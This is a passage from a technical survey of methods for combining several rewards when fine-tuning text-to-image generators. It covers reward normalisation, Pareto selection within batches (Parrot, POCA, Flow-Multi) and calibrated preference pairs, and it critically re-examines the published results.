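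However, Liu and colleagues overstate what GDPO recovers. They describe three responses that get 1, 1, 0 on one criterion and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO provides no learning signal. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. It does for each criterion separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

Image scores are mostly continuous, so exact ties are rare. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, extends the argument to this case. It proves that adding the rewards before normalising gives the same advantage to all reward vectors with the same total, while normalising each reward first can give them different advantages. But normalising first also creates other ties. Within one group, it amounts to a weighted sum with weights $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward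 $k$, and any two images that tie on this sum get the same advantage.

GDPO's experiments all used language models. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to call software tools, averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. It followed the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

Another of these experiments shows that a reward's weight may not reflect its priority. Liu and colleagues trained a larger model to solve mathematics problems correctly and to keep its answers short, which is much easier. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of answers that were too long, and only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

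Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, GDPO's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. This rule is not a weighted sum, because the value of a short answer depends on whether it is correct.

Developers of image generators have started to combine these ideas. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) separately normalises the scores for human preference, prompt faithfulness and explicit constraints. It also uses a prompt-dependent gate and a veto meant to prevent reward hacking.

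### Does normalising first help image generators?

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on images in *Multi-GRPO*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write requested words in a requested colour, such as "Campfire Brew" in orange on a mug, using 17,641 prompts for training and 914 for testing. The first reward measured how closely the lettering matched the requested words. The second was the probability that a vision-language model would answer "yes" when asked about the colour. The third was PickScore divided by 26.

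The division puts all three rewards between 0 and 1, but it doesn't equalise their influence. The original generator already averaged 0.855 on the scaled PickScore, and the main Multi-GRPO run raised it to only 0.897. Lettering accuracy had far more room to improve, and rose from 0.654 to 0.938.

| Version | Colour | Lettering | PickScore ÷ 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.814 | 0.654 | 0.855 |
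| Flow-GRPO, raw scores added with equal weights | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.869 |
| Multi-GRPO | 0.952 | 0.938 | 0.897 |
| Multi-GRPO with a larger advantage | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.915 |

Multi-GRPO's gain on PickScore was three times that of the raw sum, though its lettering score was 0.005 lower. We would expect this if PickScore had too little influence on the raw sum. Normalisation explains only part of the gain, because Multi-GRPO also changes how the generator explores. Several images share their first steps and then branch, which gives a better estimate of how good those early steps were. When Lyu and colleagues added only the branching, all three rewards generally rose, but PickScore rose only modestly. Adding normalisation produced most of the improvement in PickScore.

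Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a larger weight could match the effect of normalising. Raising the weight on PickScore to 4, 7 and 10 in the raw sum improved PickScore but lowered the other two rewards. The normalised version had the best lettering and colour of these runs, and a higher PickScore than the run with a weight of 4. They conclude that normalising does more than change a weight. That is plausible, since normalising sets different effective weights for every prompt, which no fixed weight can do. But they don't state whether the normalised run in this comparison also used branching, which could account for part of its lead.

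Multi-GRPO normally divides the summed advantage by the number of rewards, here three. Removing the division leaves the balance between rewards unchanged but triples the weight of the advantage relative to the KL penalty. The last row of the table shows that this improved all three rewards, and improved colour and lettering by more than switching from the raw sum to Multi-GRPO had.

For three uncorrelated rewards, the sum of the normalised rewards has a standard deviation of 1.73, or 0.58 after dividing by three, compared with 1 in ordinary GRPO. The methods in the table therefore differ in the size of the training signal as well as in how they combine rewards, and a fair comparison would first match that size. All the scores come from the rewards used in training, so they don't show whether people would prefer the pictures.

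### A balanced image that no weights select

Weighted sums also have a limit unrelated to scale. Suppose a generator can make three images for a prompt, and they receive these scores for aesthetics and text alignment: X gets (1, 0), Y gets (0, 1) and Z gets (0.45, 0.45). X might be a beautiful picture of the wrong subject, Y an ugly picture of the right subject, and Z a compromise. None of the three dominates another, so Z is on the Pareto front.

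If the first reward has a weight of $w$ and the second a weight of $1-w$, X totals $w$, Y totals $1-w$ and Z totals 0.45 for every $w$. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so X or Y always beats Z. Z still loses if the rewards are normalised first, because normalising only changes the weights.

A KL penalty weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. Suppose the pretrained model makes Z 80% of the time and X and Y 10% each. With weights of 0.5 and $\beta=0.05$, training multiplies the odds of X and of Y against Z by $e^{0.05/0.05}\approx 2.7$, and Z's share falls to about 60%. Z, the balanced image, remains common because the pretrained model made it often, even though X and Y have higher weighted rewards. As $\beta$ shrinks, Z's share approaches zero.

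Weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front for single images, but mostly not for whole generators, which developers usually compare by their average scores. A generator that makes X half the time and Y half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats Z on both rewards. A generator that always makes Z is therefore not on the front of averages, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it if averages are what matter.

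More generally, if one generator averages $a$ and another averages $b$, a generator that imitates the first with probability $\lambda$ and the second otherwise averages $\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b$. When such mixing is possible, the set of achievable averages has no dents, and every point on its front maximises some weighted sum. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the answer likewise depends on the geometry of the achievable returns and on the function that combines them. Dents can't be ruled out in practice, because a real network may be unable to mix freely and training may stop at a poor local solution. But a claim that weighted sums miss balanced generators requires evidence of such a dent, which an example made of single images doesn't provide.

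Even when the Pareto front has no dents, weights can make the trade-off hard to control. With equal weights, a generator that always makes X, one that always makes Y and one that makes any mixture of the two have the same total reward, 0.5. Without a KL penalty, a slight change in the weights would switch the best generator from one that makes only X to one that makes only Y.

The generator that averages (0.5, 0.5) makes only X and Y, so none of its pictures is balanced. If every image should be balanced, the developer has to reward balance in each image, for instance by using the lower of its two scores. X and Y then get 0 and Z gets 0.45, so Z wins. But if the developer averages each score across images first and then takes the lower average, the mixture gets 0.5 and Z loses again.

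*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) explains that this order makes no difference for weighted sums but can change the best policy for other functions. It recommends scoring each outcome separately when every outcome is critical, as in cancer detection, and scoring the average outcome for repeated decisions such as investments. Using the lowest score gives no credit for improving the stronger quality, and it requires someone to decide when a beauty score and a text alignment score count as equal.

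### Weights that change during training

With fixed weights, a reward may also reach its ceiling early and keep influencing the updates while others still have room to rise. In language models, *SAW* (2026) observed one reward levelling off quickly while another was still changing, so it uses weights that vary by stage.

*APEX* (2026) applies the idea to images. It normalises each reward within the group and gives each one a priority, which is the product of three factors:

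$$\Psi_k=\frac{\|\nabla J_k\|}{\sum_\ell\|\nabla J_\ell\|}\;\Big(1+\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{\ell\ne k}\min(0,\cos\phi_{k\ell})\Big)\;\Big(1+\max\big(0,\tfrac{U_k-\bar R_k}{U_k}\big)\Big)$$

The first fraction is large when the reward has a steep gradient, so a small change in the generator would raise the reward a lot. The middle factor falls when that gradient points against the gradients of the other rewards, where $\phi_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the gradients of rewards $k$ and $\ell$. The last factor grows with the distance between the current score $\bar R_k$ and an estimated ceiling $U_k$. The weights are then $w_k=e^{\Psi_k}/\sum_\ell e^{\Psi_\ell}$, so they are positive and add up to one.

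The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,200 steps on four rewards: lettering accuracy, PickScore, the aesthetic score and DeQA, which measures distortions and other image flaws. The training prompts all asked for images containing written words. The quality scores in the table come from a separate prompt set, DrawBench.

| Version | Lettering | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetic score |
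|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Trained on lettering only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 |
| Trained on PickScore only | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 |
| Raw scores, equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

When the raw scores were added with equal weights, the generator improved most on lettering and less on the other rewards. *APEX* calls this "variance hijacking" because the reward with the widest spread of scores largely determines what the generator learns. The generator trained with APEX scored higher on three rewards but 0.05 lower on lettering, so neither generator Pareto-dominates the other.

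The paper also reports a 10.9-fold gain in hypervolume, which for a single model is the product of its improvements over a reference point. Multiplying four improvements makes moderate differences look very large. The reported gain is 3.2-fold when the paper uses a different reference point and a series of checkpoints.

The results don't establish that changing the weights caused the improvement. APEX differs from its baseline in both normalisation and adaptive weights, and the researchers report no run that combines normalisation with fixed equal weights. In a shorter test, they kept the adaptive weights but removed the normalisation, and the three quality scores stagnated, which suggests that normalisation was the main cause. Removing any one of the three factors from the priority formula cut hypervolume by 10% to 15%, but the main results come from single runs, and the paper doesn't indicate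 how much such figures vary by chance.

Judging by the formula, the weights may not have moved much. If the four gradients are equally large and don't conflict, the paper's scores from early in training give weights between 24% and 27%. If lettering had 70% of the total gradient size and the other rewards 10% each, lettering would get 47% of the weight. The paper reports that lettering had consistently large gradients, so the formula's gradient-size factor favours the reward that supposedly had too much influence.

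After adding the normalised rewards, APEX normalises the total again within the same group to keep the size of the updates steady as the weights change. This brings back the tie that GDPO was designed to remove. In the example with two responses, the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71 whether the better response passes one criterion or both. GDPO avoids this by doing its second normalisation across the whole batch.

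### What normalising leaves undecided

Normalising removes arbitrary differences in scale, such as one scorer using a range from 1 to 10 and another producing numbers near 0.28, but the weights still have to be chosen. Equal weights on normalised rewards make one standard deviation of beauty worth one standard deviation of text alignment, and those standard deviations depend on what the generator produces. If its pictures are all about equally pretty, small differences in beauty get a large effective weight. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly calls GDPO's normalisation "a form of implicit reward weighting" in which conflicting gradients can still interfere with each other.

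The effective weights also shift as training succeeds. Suppose lettering is marked right or wrong, and only one image in a group of 24 gets it wrong. Normalising gives that image an advantage of about −4.8 on lettering and each of the others +0.2. A correction this strong may be welcome for a spelling mistake, but a continuous scorer can produce the same pattern when one image scores only slightly lower than the rest.

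When all 24 images for a prompt have correct lettering, the lettering reward contributes nothing for that prompt. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that under idealised GDPO, a reward's share of the signal across a batch is proportional to how often it varies within a group. A reward that is tied for four out of five prompts therefore contributes only on the fifth. The paper proposes additional weights to compensate.

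Normalising also doesn't stop overlapping rewards from counting the same quality twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards still strengthen each other's influence on the total. Suppose a developer adds an aesthetic score, PickScore and a text alignment score with equal weights. If the first two have a correlation of 0.8 and text alignment is uncorrelated with either, the resulting advantage has a correlation of 0.84 with each of the first two and only 0.47 with text alignment. A weight of 1.8 on text alignment would make all three correlations equal. Whether they should be equal depends on how much the developer cares about each quality, which the scores don't measure.

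## How does Pareto selection within a batch work, and what did it achieve?

A training program can compare the images in a batch, discard every image that another one dominates, and learn from the rest. Comparing images this way, instead of adding up their rewards, requires no weights. *Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) brought this method to text-to-image training with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and later systems adapted it to GRPO.

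### One round of Parrot

Parrot trains the image generator together with a language model that expands the user's prompt. For example, the language model might expand "a boat" to describe a boat in the middle of a lake at sunset. The model is a version of Google's PaLM 2 that was first trained for this task on 360,000 pairs of short and expanded prompts from the Promptist project.

The rewards are VILA for aesthetics, the CLIP score for text alignment, a human preference score that the team trained on Pick-a-Pic, and a sentiment score, which estimates how strongly a picture evokes positive emotions. Each round starts from one prompt and makes four passes, one per reward. A pass has five steps:

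1. The language model expands the prompt, and the program puts a tag in front of it that names the reward for this pass.
2. The generator makes a batch of images from the tagged prompt.
3. All four reward models score every image.
4. The program compares the images pair by pair and keeps the non-dominated set $P$.
5. The program updates both networks with the reward for this pass, counting it as zero for every dominated image.

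For the image generator, the update over all $K$ passes is

$$\nabla J_\theta=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_k(x_0^i,c_k)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c_k,t)$$

Here $c_k$ is the prompt with the tag for reward $k$, and $|P|$ is the number of surviving images. This is the ordinary policy gradient, restricted to the survivors. A matching update to the language model makes an expansion more probable in proportion to the reward of the image it led to.

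The scores from all four reward models determine which images are selected, but only one model's score determines how strongly a pass reinforces them. Each reward's tag lets the generator learn a different behaviour for that reward. After training, the user normally puts all four tags in front of the prompt.

Expanding a prompt can bury what the user asked for. When Parrot expanded "a shiba inu" into a scene with a field of flowers and a sunset, the dog became a small figure in a landscape. Lee and colleagues therefore steer generation with both versions of the prompt. At each step the generator predicts the noise three times: with the original prompt $c$, with the expanded prompt $\hat c$, and with no prompt. It then exaggerates the difference that each prompt makes:

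$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+w_1\big[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big]+w_2\big[\epsilon(\hat c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big]$$

They set both $w_1$ and $w_2$ to 5.

### Which images survive

Suppose a batch has six images with the following scores.

| Image | Aesthetics | Text alignment | Preference | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | stays |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | stays |
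| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | dropped |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | stays |
| E | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 | stays |
| F | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 | dropped |

B beats C on all three rewards, and D beats F on all three, so selection drops C and F. It keeps the other four because no image dominates any of them. D is ugly and has a lower total than C, but it stays because no other image in the batch matches the prompt as well. C is more balanced, but it goes because B is the same kind of image and slightly better.

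Pareto selection uses only the order of the images' scores on each reward, so the same images would survive if one scorer used a range from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. This avoids the scale problem that weighted sums of raw scores have.

Ignoring the size of a lead also has a drawback. If C's text alignment were 0.61 instead of 0.5, it would beat B by 0.01 on that reward and be kept, even though B leads by 0.1 on both other rewards. No reward model is accurate enough for a difference of 0.01 to mean much.

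Pareto selection removes images that are worse all round than another in the batch. The image with the highest score on any one reward therefore always survives, barring ties, however badly it scores on the others. An image of the wrong subject survives if it has the highest aesthetic score in the batch, and so does an image whose top score comes from a flaw in one of the scorers.

### Adding rewards weakens the selection

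The more rewards there are, the harder it is for one image to dominate another. If the scores are independent of one another and have no ties, the average number of survivors has an exact formula. Let $M(n,d)$ be that number for $n$ images and $d$ rewards, and sort the images from best to worst on the last reward. Only the $i-1$ images above the one in position $i$ can dominate it, and they already beat it on the last reward. It therefore survives exactly when it is non-dominated among the first $i$ images on the other $d-1$ rewards. Each of those $i$ images has the same chance of that, namely $M(i,d-1)/i$. Adding up the chances gives

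$$M(n,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M(i,d-1)}{i},\qquad M(n,1)=1$$

With two rewards, the average number of survivors in a batch of $n$ images is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n$, or about 6 out of 256. Bentley, Kung and colleagues also derived a recurrence for this average in *On the Average Number of Maxima in a set of Vectors* (1998), and showed that with $d$ rewards it grows no faster than a multiple of $(\ln n)^{d-1}$. The number of survivors thus rises slowly with batch size but quickly with the number of rewards.

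| Images compared | Two rewards | Three rewards | Four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 72% | 85% |
| 16 | 21% | 41% | 59% |
| 24 | 16% | 33% | 52% |
| 256 | 2% | 8% | 17% |

A batch of 256 makes the selection fairly strict even with four rewards. GRPO compares only the images made for one prompt, often 24 or fewer. In a group that small, half or more of the images would pass Pareto selection if the four rewards were independent.

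Real scores are correlated, so the number of surviving images depends on how much the rewards agree. Only one image would survive if all the rewards ranked the batch in the same order, while nearly all would survive if the rewards conflicted strongly. Lee and colleagues found that 20% to 30% of a batch of 256 survived, somewhat above the 17% expected for independent scores, so Parrot's four rewards probably conflicted a little within a batch. The share also rose slightly during training, as one would expect if rewards conflict more as a generator improves, but a small rise in one system is weak evidence for that.

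### Does Parrot avoid weights?

Parrot's selection step keeps many trade-offs among the rewards and doesn't choose among them, although Lee and colleagues write that Parrot "automatically identifies the optimal trade-off among different rewards". The update that follows sets the balance, because it reinforces some of the selected images more than others.

If the tags had no effect and all three passes used the same six images from the example, the passes together would reinforce A with a total strength of 1.6, B and E with 1.9 each, and D with 1.5. These totals are the equally weighted sums of each image's raw scores. C and F would get zero. In this simplified case, Parrot is equivalent to removing the dominated images and then using an equally weighted sum of the rewards.

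Equal weights on raw scores also bring back the problem of scale. Images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 average 0.58 on Parrot's aesthetic score and 0.19 on its human preference score, so the pass for aesthetics reinforces a typical image that survives selection about three times as strongly as the pass for preference. Parrot's training also caps the gradient's size at a very low level, which may even out such differences, but then the cap would determine the balance between the rewards.

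Whether an image survives matters more than these differences, though. Every raw reward is positive, so a zero counts against an image, because raising the probability of the survivors lowers that of other images. Suppose a quarter of the batch survives and every survivor scores 0.58. Subtracting the batch average from every reward doesn't change the expected update, so the effect is the same as giving the survivors +0.435 and the dominated images −0.145. Differences among the survivors are usually much smaller than that gap, so Parrot largely trains the generator to imitate the survivors.

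The tags distinguish Parrot from a plain weighted sum, and they work. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from the names of common animals. With only the text alignment tag, the text alignment score was higher; with only the aesthetics tag, the aesthetic score was higher; and with both tags, the scores fell in between. In the published algorithm, however, each training prompt carries one tag, while the finished system normally gets all four at once. The final balance therefore depends on how the network generalises from single tags to a combination absent from training.

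Selecting non-dominated images also does not guarantee a non-dominated generator. The three images from the discussion of weighted sums, X with scores of (1, 0), Y with (0, 1) and Z with (0.45, 0.45), all survive selection. But a generator that makes X and Y equally often averages (0.5, 0.5), so it dominates one that always makes Z. Selection keeps balanced images like Z in the update, but the update reinforces Z with a total reward of 0.9, compared with 1.0 each for X and Y.

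### Parrot's results

Lee and colleagues tested several versions on the 1,632 Parti prompts, with 32 images per prompt. They always measured text alignment against the user's original prompt. The last column averages the other four.

| Version | Text alignment | Aesthetics | Preference | Sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without expanded prompts* | | | | | |
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.232 | 0.576 | 0.193 | 0.301 | 0.325 |
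| DPOK, equally weighted sum | 0.234 | 0.581 | 0.193 | 0.301 | 0.327 |
| Full Parrot, expansion switched off | 0.236 | 0.603 | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.335 |
| Parrot, only the image generator tuned | 0.251 | 0.707 | 0.334 | 0.305 | 0.399 |
| *With expanded prompts* | | | | | |
| Promptist | 0.145 | 0.678 | 0.276 | 0.252 | 0.338 |
| Parrot, preference reward only | 0.154 | 0.596 | 0.353 | 0.256 | 0.340 |
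| Parrot, only the language model tuned | 0.166 | 0.649 | 0.262 | 0.313 | 0.347 |
| Parrot, networks tuned separately | 0.166 | 0.631 | 0.257 | 0.308 | 0.340 |
| Parrot, no guidance by the original prompt | 0.162 | 0.716 | 0.343 | 0.313 | 0.383 |
| Full Parrot | 0.167 | 0.740 | 0.341 | 0.313 | 0.390 |

Full Parrot raised the scores for aesthetics, preference and sentiment, but text alignment fell by 28%, from 0.232 to 0.167. The version that tuned only the image generator improved on the original in all four scores and has the highest average in the table. It is also simpler, since it needs no language model. Full Parrot scores higher than this version on everything except text alignment, so neither dominates the other, but anyone who cares much about text alignment would choose the simpler one.

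The CLIP score may exaggerate the loss of text alignment, because prompt expansion adds things the user didn't mention and Ba and colleagues argue that the score undervalues pictures with extra detail. Still, every version with expanded prompts scores far lower than every version without them. Guidance by the original prompt raised text alignment only from 0.162 to 0.167, while aesthetics rose from 0.716 to 0.740.

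Training the two networks together raised the average to 0.390, compared with 0.340 when they were trained separately and then combined, and 0.347 when only the language model was tuned. However, the jointly trained generator depends on expanded prompts, and the average dropped to 0.335 without them. Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to the mismatch between training and test prompts.

Using several rewards also helped. Full Parrot scored 0.341 on human preference, close to the 0.353 of the version trained on that reward alone, and it scored much higher on aesthetics and sentiment.

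The table doesn't show whether Pareto selection was responsible for any of this, because no row reports Parrot trained on the four rewards without it. The closest comparison is DPOK, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, which Lee and colleagues ran on an equally weighted sum of the same rewards. Its average rose by only 0.58%, compared with 22.6% for Parrot's image-generator version. Weighted sums have produced large gains in other experiments, so such a small gain suggests that the DPOK run was poorly tuned or very short. DPOK is also a different algorithm, which could explain the gap as easily as Pareto selection could.

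The only direct comparisons are in figures. One plots training curves for Parrot and two weighted sums, one with equal weights and the other with 0.7 on aesthetics and 0.1 on each of the other three rewards. Parrot's scores rose on all four rewards. According to the caption, the weighted sums lowered both the preference and sentiment scores, but according to the main text, they lowered sentiment and notably improved preference. Another figure shows better scores with selection than without it on the animal prompts, and a third shows sample pictures for a few prompts. Lee and colleagues didn't try weighted sums of normalised rewards, which are a stronger baseline than sums of raw rewards.

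The Parrot user study compared five systems on 100 Parti prompts: the original generator, DPOK, Promptist, Parrot without prompt expansion, and full Parrot. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the original prompt and five images in random order, then picked the best image by a single criterion: aesthetics, overall preference, text alignment or positive emotion. They chose full Parrot most often on all four criteria.

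The raters' result for text alignment contradicts the CLIP score, which was much lower for full Parrot than for the original generator. The raters may have been right, with harmless detail lowering the CLIP score, or they may have judged pictures to be better matches partly because they were attractive. Either way, the study supports the system of expansion, joint training, tags and selection as a whole. It did not include the version with the highest average score or any version without Pareto selection.

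### Keeping the worst images as well

*POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the selection rule. It uses images that contain lettering, where correct spelling tends to conflict with the look of the whole picture. The generator was AnyText, and the rewards were CLIP score, HPS v2.1 and lettering accuracy. To measure accuracy, a program reads the text in the image and counts how many characters would have to change to match the requested words. The reward is one minus that count divided by the length of the longer of the two texts.

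POCA uses GRPO with 16 images per prompt and sorts each group twice. The first sort finds the non-dominated images. The second reverses the sign of every reward to find the images that don't dominate any others. Images in either set keep their GRPO advantage, and the rest get an advantage of zero. Fan and colleagues intend the first set to provide good examples and the second bad ones.

In the example with six images, the first sort selects A, B, D and E, and the second selects A, C and F. A is in both sets because it neither dominates another image nor is dominated by one. Together, the two sets include all six images. An image is removed only if another image dominates it and it dominates a third. With 16 images and three independent rewards, about 73% would remain, so this method removes far fewer images than Parrot's.

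Fan and colleagues found conflicting rewards in 50 of 100 training samples under ordinary GRPO, and they say their sorting removes such inconsistent signals. But the sorting keeps A, whose rewards conflict sharply, with the highest aesthetic score and the lowest text alignment score. The images it drops are middling ones. The sorting also can't determine the sign of A's advantage, because it counts A as both best and worst. The sign has to come from merging the three rewards into one number, which again requires weights.

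Dominance is less ambiguous when it refers to two particular outputs. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it that way for language models, training a model to favour one response over another when the first dominates the second.

The second part of POCA is a curriculum, which controls the order of the training prompts. POCA generates several images for each prompt and uses the average accuracy of their lettering to measure how easy the prompt is. The easiest 30% of prompts make up 60% of the first training stage and 10% of the third, while the share from the hardest 30% rises from 10% to 30%. POCA measures difficulty again before each stage, and each round takes about 15 hours for 20,000 prompts on eight GPUs.

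The table gives the main results for separate tests in English and Chinese. A sentence counts as correct only if every character is right. The CLIP scores are on a different scale from Parrot's.

| Version | Sentences correct, English | CLIP, English | HPS, English | Sentences correct, Chinese | HPS, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AnyText | 70.4% | 0.883 | 0.2624 | 64.5% | 0.2588 |
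| GRPO, equally weighted sum | 72.5% | 0.897 | 0.2708 | 67.8% | 0.2668 |
| Non-dominated images only | 72.3% | 0.899 | 0.2710 | 67.6% | 0.2674 |
| Worst images only | 72.7% | 0.902 | 0.2712 | 67.7% | 0.2671 |
| Both sets | 73.8% | 0.900 | 0.2700 | 68.7% | 0.2650 |
| GRPO, harmonic mean | 74.0% | 0.903 | 0.2678 | 69.1% | 0.2672 |
| Both sets and curriculum (POCA) | 76.5% | 0.899 | 0.2694 | 69.4% | 0.2653 |

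Training only on the non-dominated images, as Parrot does, performed about as well as training with the equally weighted sum. Sentence accuracy differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the other scores barely differed. Training only on the worst images did just as well. The comparison with the weighted sum is the most direct evidence on whether Parrot's selection is better, and it shows no benefit. But it covers only one generator and groups of 16 images, where the selection is much weaker than in a batch of 256, so it doesn't rule out a benefit in Parrot's own setting.

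The rule may not have carried over because zero is the lowest reward an image can get in Parrot but a middling value in GRPO, where images below the group average get negative advantages. Summing the three scores of the six example images and applying ordinary GRPO gives D an advantage of −0.48 and F, the worst image, −1.73. Setting the dominated images to zero removes F's penalty, but training still makes D less probable, even though D beats F on every reward. Keeping the worst images restores F's −1.73, which may be why using both sets worked better than using either alone.

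Even then, sentence accuracy rose by only 1.3 points over the weighted sum in English and 0.9 in Chinese, and HPS fell in both languages. Fan and colleagues describe the version with both sets as the best overall on sentence accuracy, CLIP and HPS, but it has the lowest HPS of the four selection and weighted-sum variants in each language. They don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

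In English, the curriculum, which chooses and orders the prompts, added another 2.7 points, about two thirds of POCA's 4.1-point lead over the weighted sum. In Chinese, it added 0.8 points, about as much as Pareto selection.

A simple formula did as well as the two-way selection. The harmonic mean of three rewards,

$$R=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{r_1}+\dfrac{1}{r_2}+\dfrac{1}{r_3}},$$

is high only when all three are reasonably high, so it rewards balance within each image. For B in the example it is 0.63, and for D it is 0.35, a much wider gap than between their plain averages of 0.63 and 0.50. In the test it gave slightly more correct sentences than selection with both sets in both languages, with a lower HPS in English and a higher one in Chinese. Fan and colleagues present this comparison as a win for POCA, which it is, but POCA also had the curriculum.

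They repeated the work on a larger generator, Glyph-SDXL-v2. Selection raised the share of correct English sentences from 59.5% to 61.2%, and the curriculum raised it to 62.2%. CLIP and HPS scores also rose. This shows that the training works on a second generator, but without a weighted sum for comparison it is little evidence about the selection itself. In a study with 22 participants and 50 sets of images, people preferred POCA to both the original AnyText and ordinary GRPO on accuracy of the lettering, match to the prompt and aesthetics. That study didn't test the selection separately from the curriculum.

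### Selection in groups of four

*Flow-Multi* (Lee and Choi, 2026) applied Parrot's rule to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The four rewards are an aesthetic score, PickScore, the CLIP score and the GenEval check. The generator makes only four images per prompt, for 48 prompts at a time, and the program looks for dominated images within each group of four.

With four independent rewards, 85% of the images would be kept, so a typical group would lose one image or none. If all four images got the same GenEval result, selection would depend on the other three rewards, and 72% would be kept. Lee and Choi logged the actual share during training but don't report it.

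After the selection they add the four rewards with equal weights, so the balance among the survivors comes from a weighted sum. Their published formula doesn't put the rewards on a common scale first. The program then subtracts the average total of all survivors in the batch, divides by the standard deviation, and gives the dominated images an advantage of zero. If the six example images were the whole batch, the advantages would be:

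| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70 | +0.98 | 0 | −1.26 | +0.98 | 0 |

D would get the strongest push downwards, and F, which D dominates, would get none. The average also covers all 48 prompts instead of one, so a good image for a difficult prompt can get a negative advantage because other prompts are easier.

On GenEval, Flow-Multi raised the generator's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.87. Most of the gain came from placing objects correctly (0.27 to 0.80) and giving each object the right attributes (0.55 to 0.80). The test prompts were separate from the training prompts, but GenEval was one of the rewards, and Lee and Choi acknowledge that training and testing used the same detector.

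The other scores barely changed. The aesthetic score went from 5.80 to 5.86 and the CLIP score stayed at 0.28, while PickScore slipped from 22.32 to 22.23, even though it was also a training reward. The generator learned to compose scenes correctly without making its images uglier. That is useful, but it falls short of the balanced improvement across several rewards that Lee and Choi claim.

Lee and Choi compared their method with their own run of Flow-GRPO on a single reward, which reached only 0.72 on GenEval and lowered the aesthetic score to 5.63. Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, had reported 0.95 after training on GenEval itself. Lee and Choi's run is a weak baseline because it gained only 0.02 on GenEval, compared with 0.32 in the original. They also did not train on their four rewards without Pareto selection. Their conclusion mentions human evaluations, but they present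 only automatic scores.

*ParetoSlider* includes an outside test of Flow-Multi that trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to balance photorealism against the look of a sketch. Flow-Multi produced a generator with one fixed compromise between the two styles, and the paper's own adjustable model offered settings that dominated that compromise.

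## How can conflicting rewards be turned into preference pairs?

Suppose someone asks an image generator for two dogs on a beach. One picture is beautiful but shows only one dog, and another shows both dogs in dull light. An aesthetic scorer gives the first picture a higher score, while a text alignment scorer gives the second a higher score. DPO and similar methods train on pairs with a labeled winner and loser, so developers need a rule for choosing a winner or discarding the pair.

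Pairs on which rewards conflict are common. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, compared the human choices in Pick-a-Pic with those implied by four scorers: the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore. All five choices matched on only 18% of the pairs, compared with about 6% if each choice were random. The aesthetic predictor's choices were nearly uncorrelated with the other four sets (−0.07 to 0.11), while those of CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore had correlations of 0.42 to 0.47 with one another.

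The simplest rule is to keep a pair only when one image beats the other on every reward. *VIBE* (2026), which describes a system for editing images from written instructions, applies this rule to two rewards, instruction following and beauty. It reports that the filter matched or outperformed more complex ways of choosing pairs. With two unrelated rewards, the filter keeps half the pairs. Each additional unrelated reward halves that number, so with four rewards one pair in eight would remain.

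### From scores to win rates

CaPO, which Lee and colleagues developed at Google, takes its pairs from a larger group of images and puts the rewards on a common scale first. For each reward $r$, the program computes how often each of the 16 images for a prompt would be expected to beat the others:

$$R_{\text{ca}}(x_i,c)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(x_i,c)-r(x_j,c)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry function. The result, called the calibrated reward, lies between 0 and 1.

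MPS was trained on human choices under this kind of model, so the conversion suits it. VILA and VQAScore were not, but Lee and colleagues still apply the same function to VILA's ratings. For VQAScore, they set the probability that an image scoring $s$ beats one scoring $s'$ to $s/(s+s')$.

The table works through both conversions for three images.

| Image | VILA | VQAScore | Calibrated aesthetics | Calibrated text alignment | Mean |
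|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7.0 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Q | 6.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
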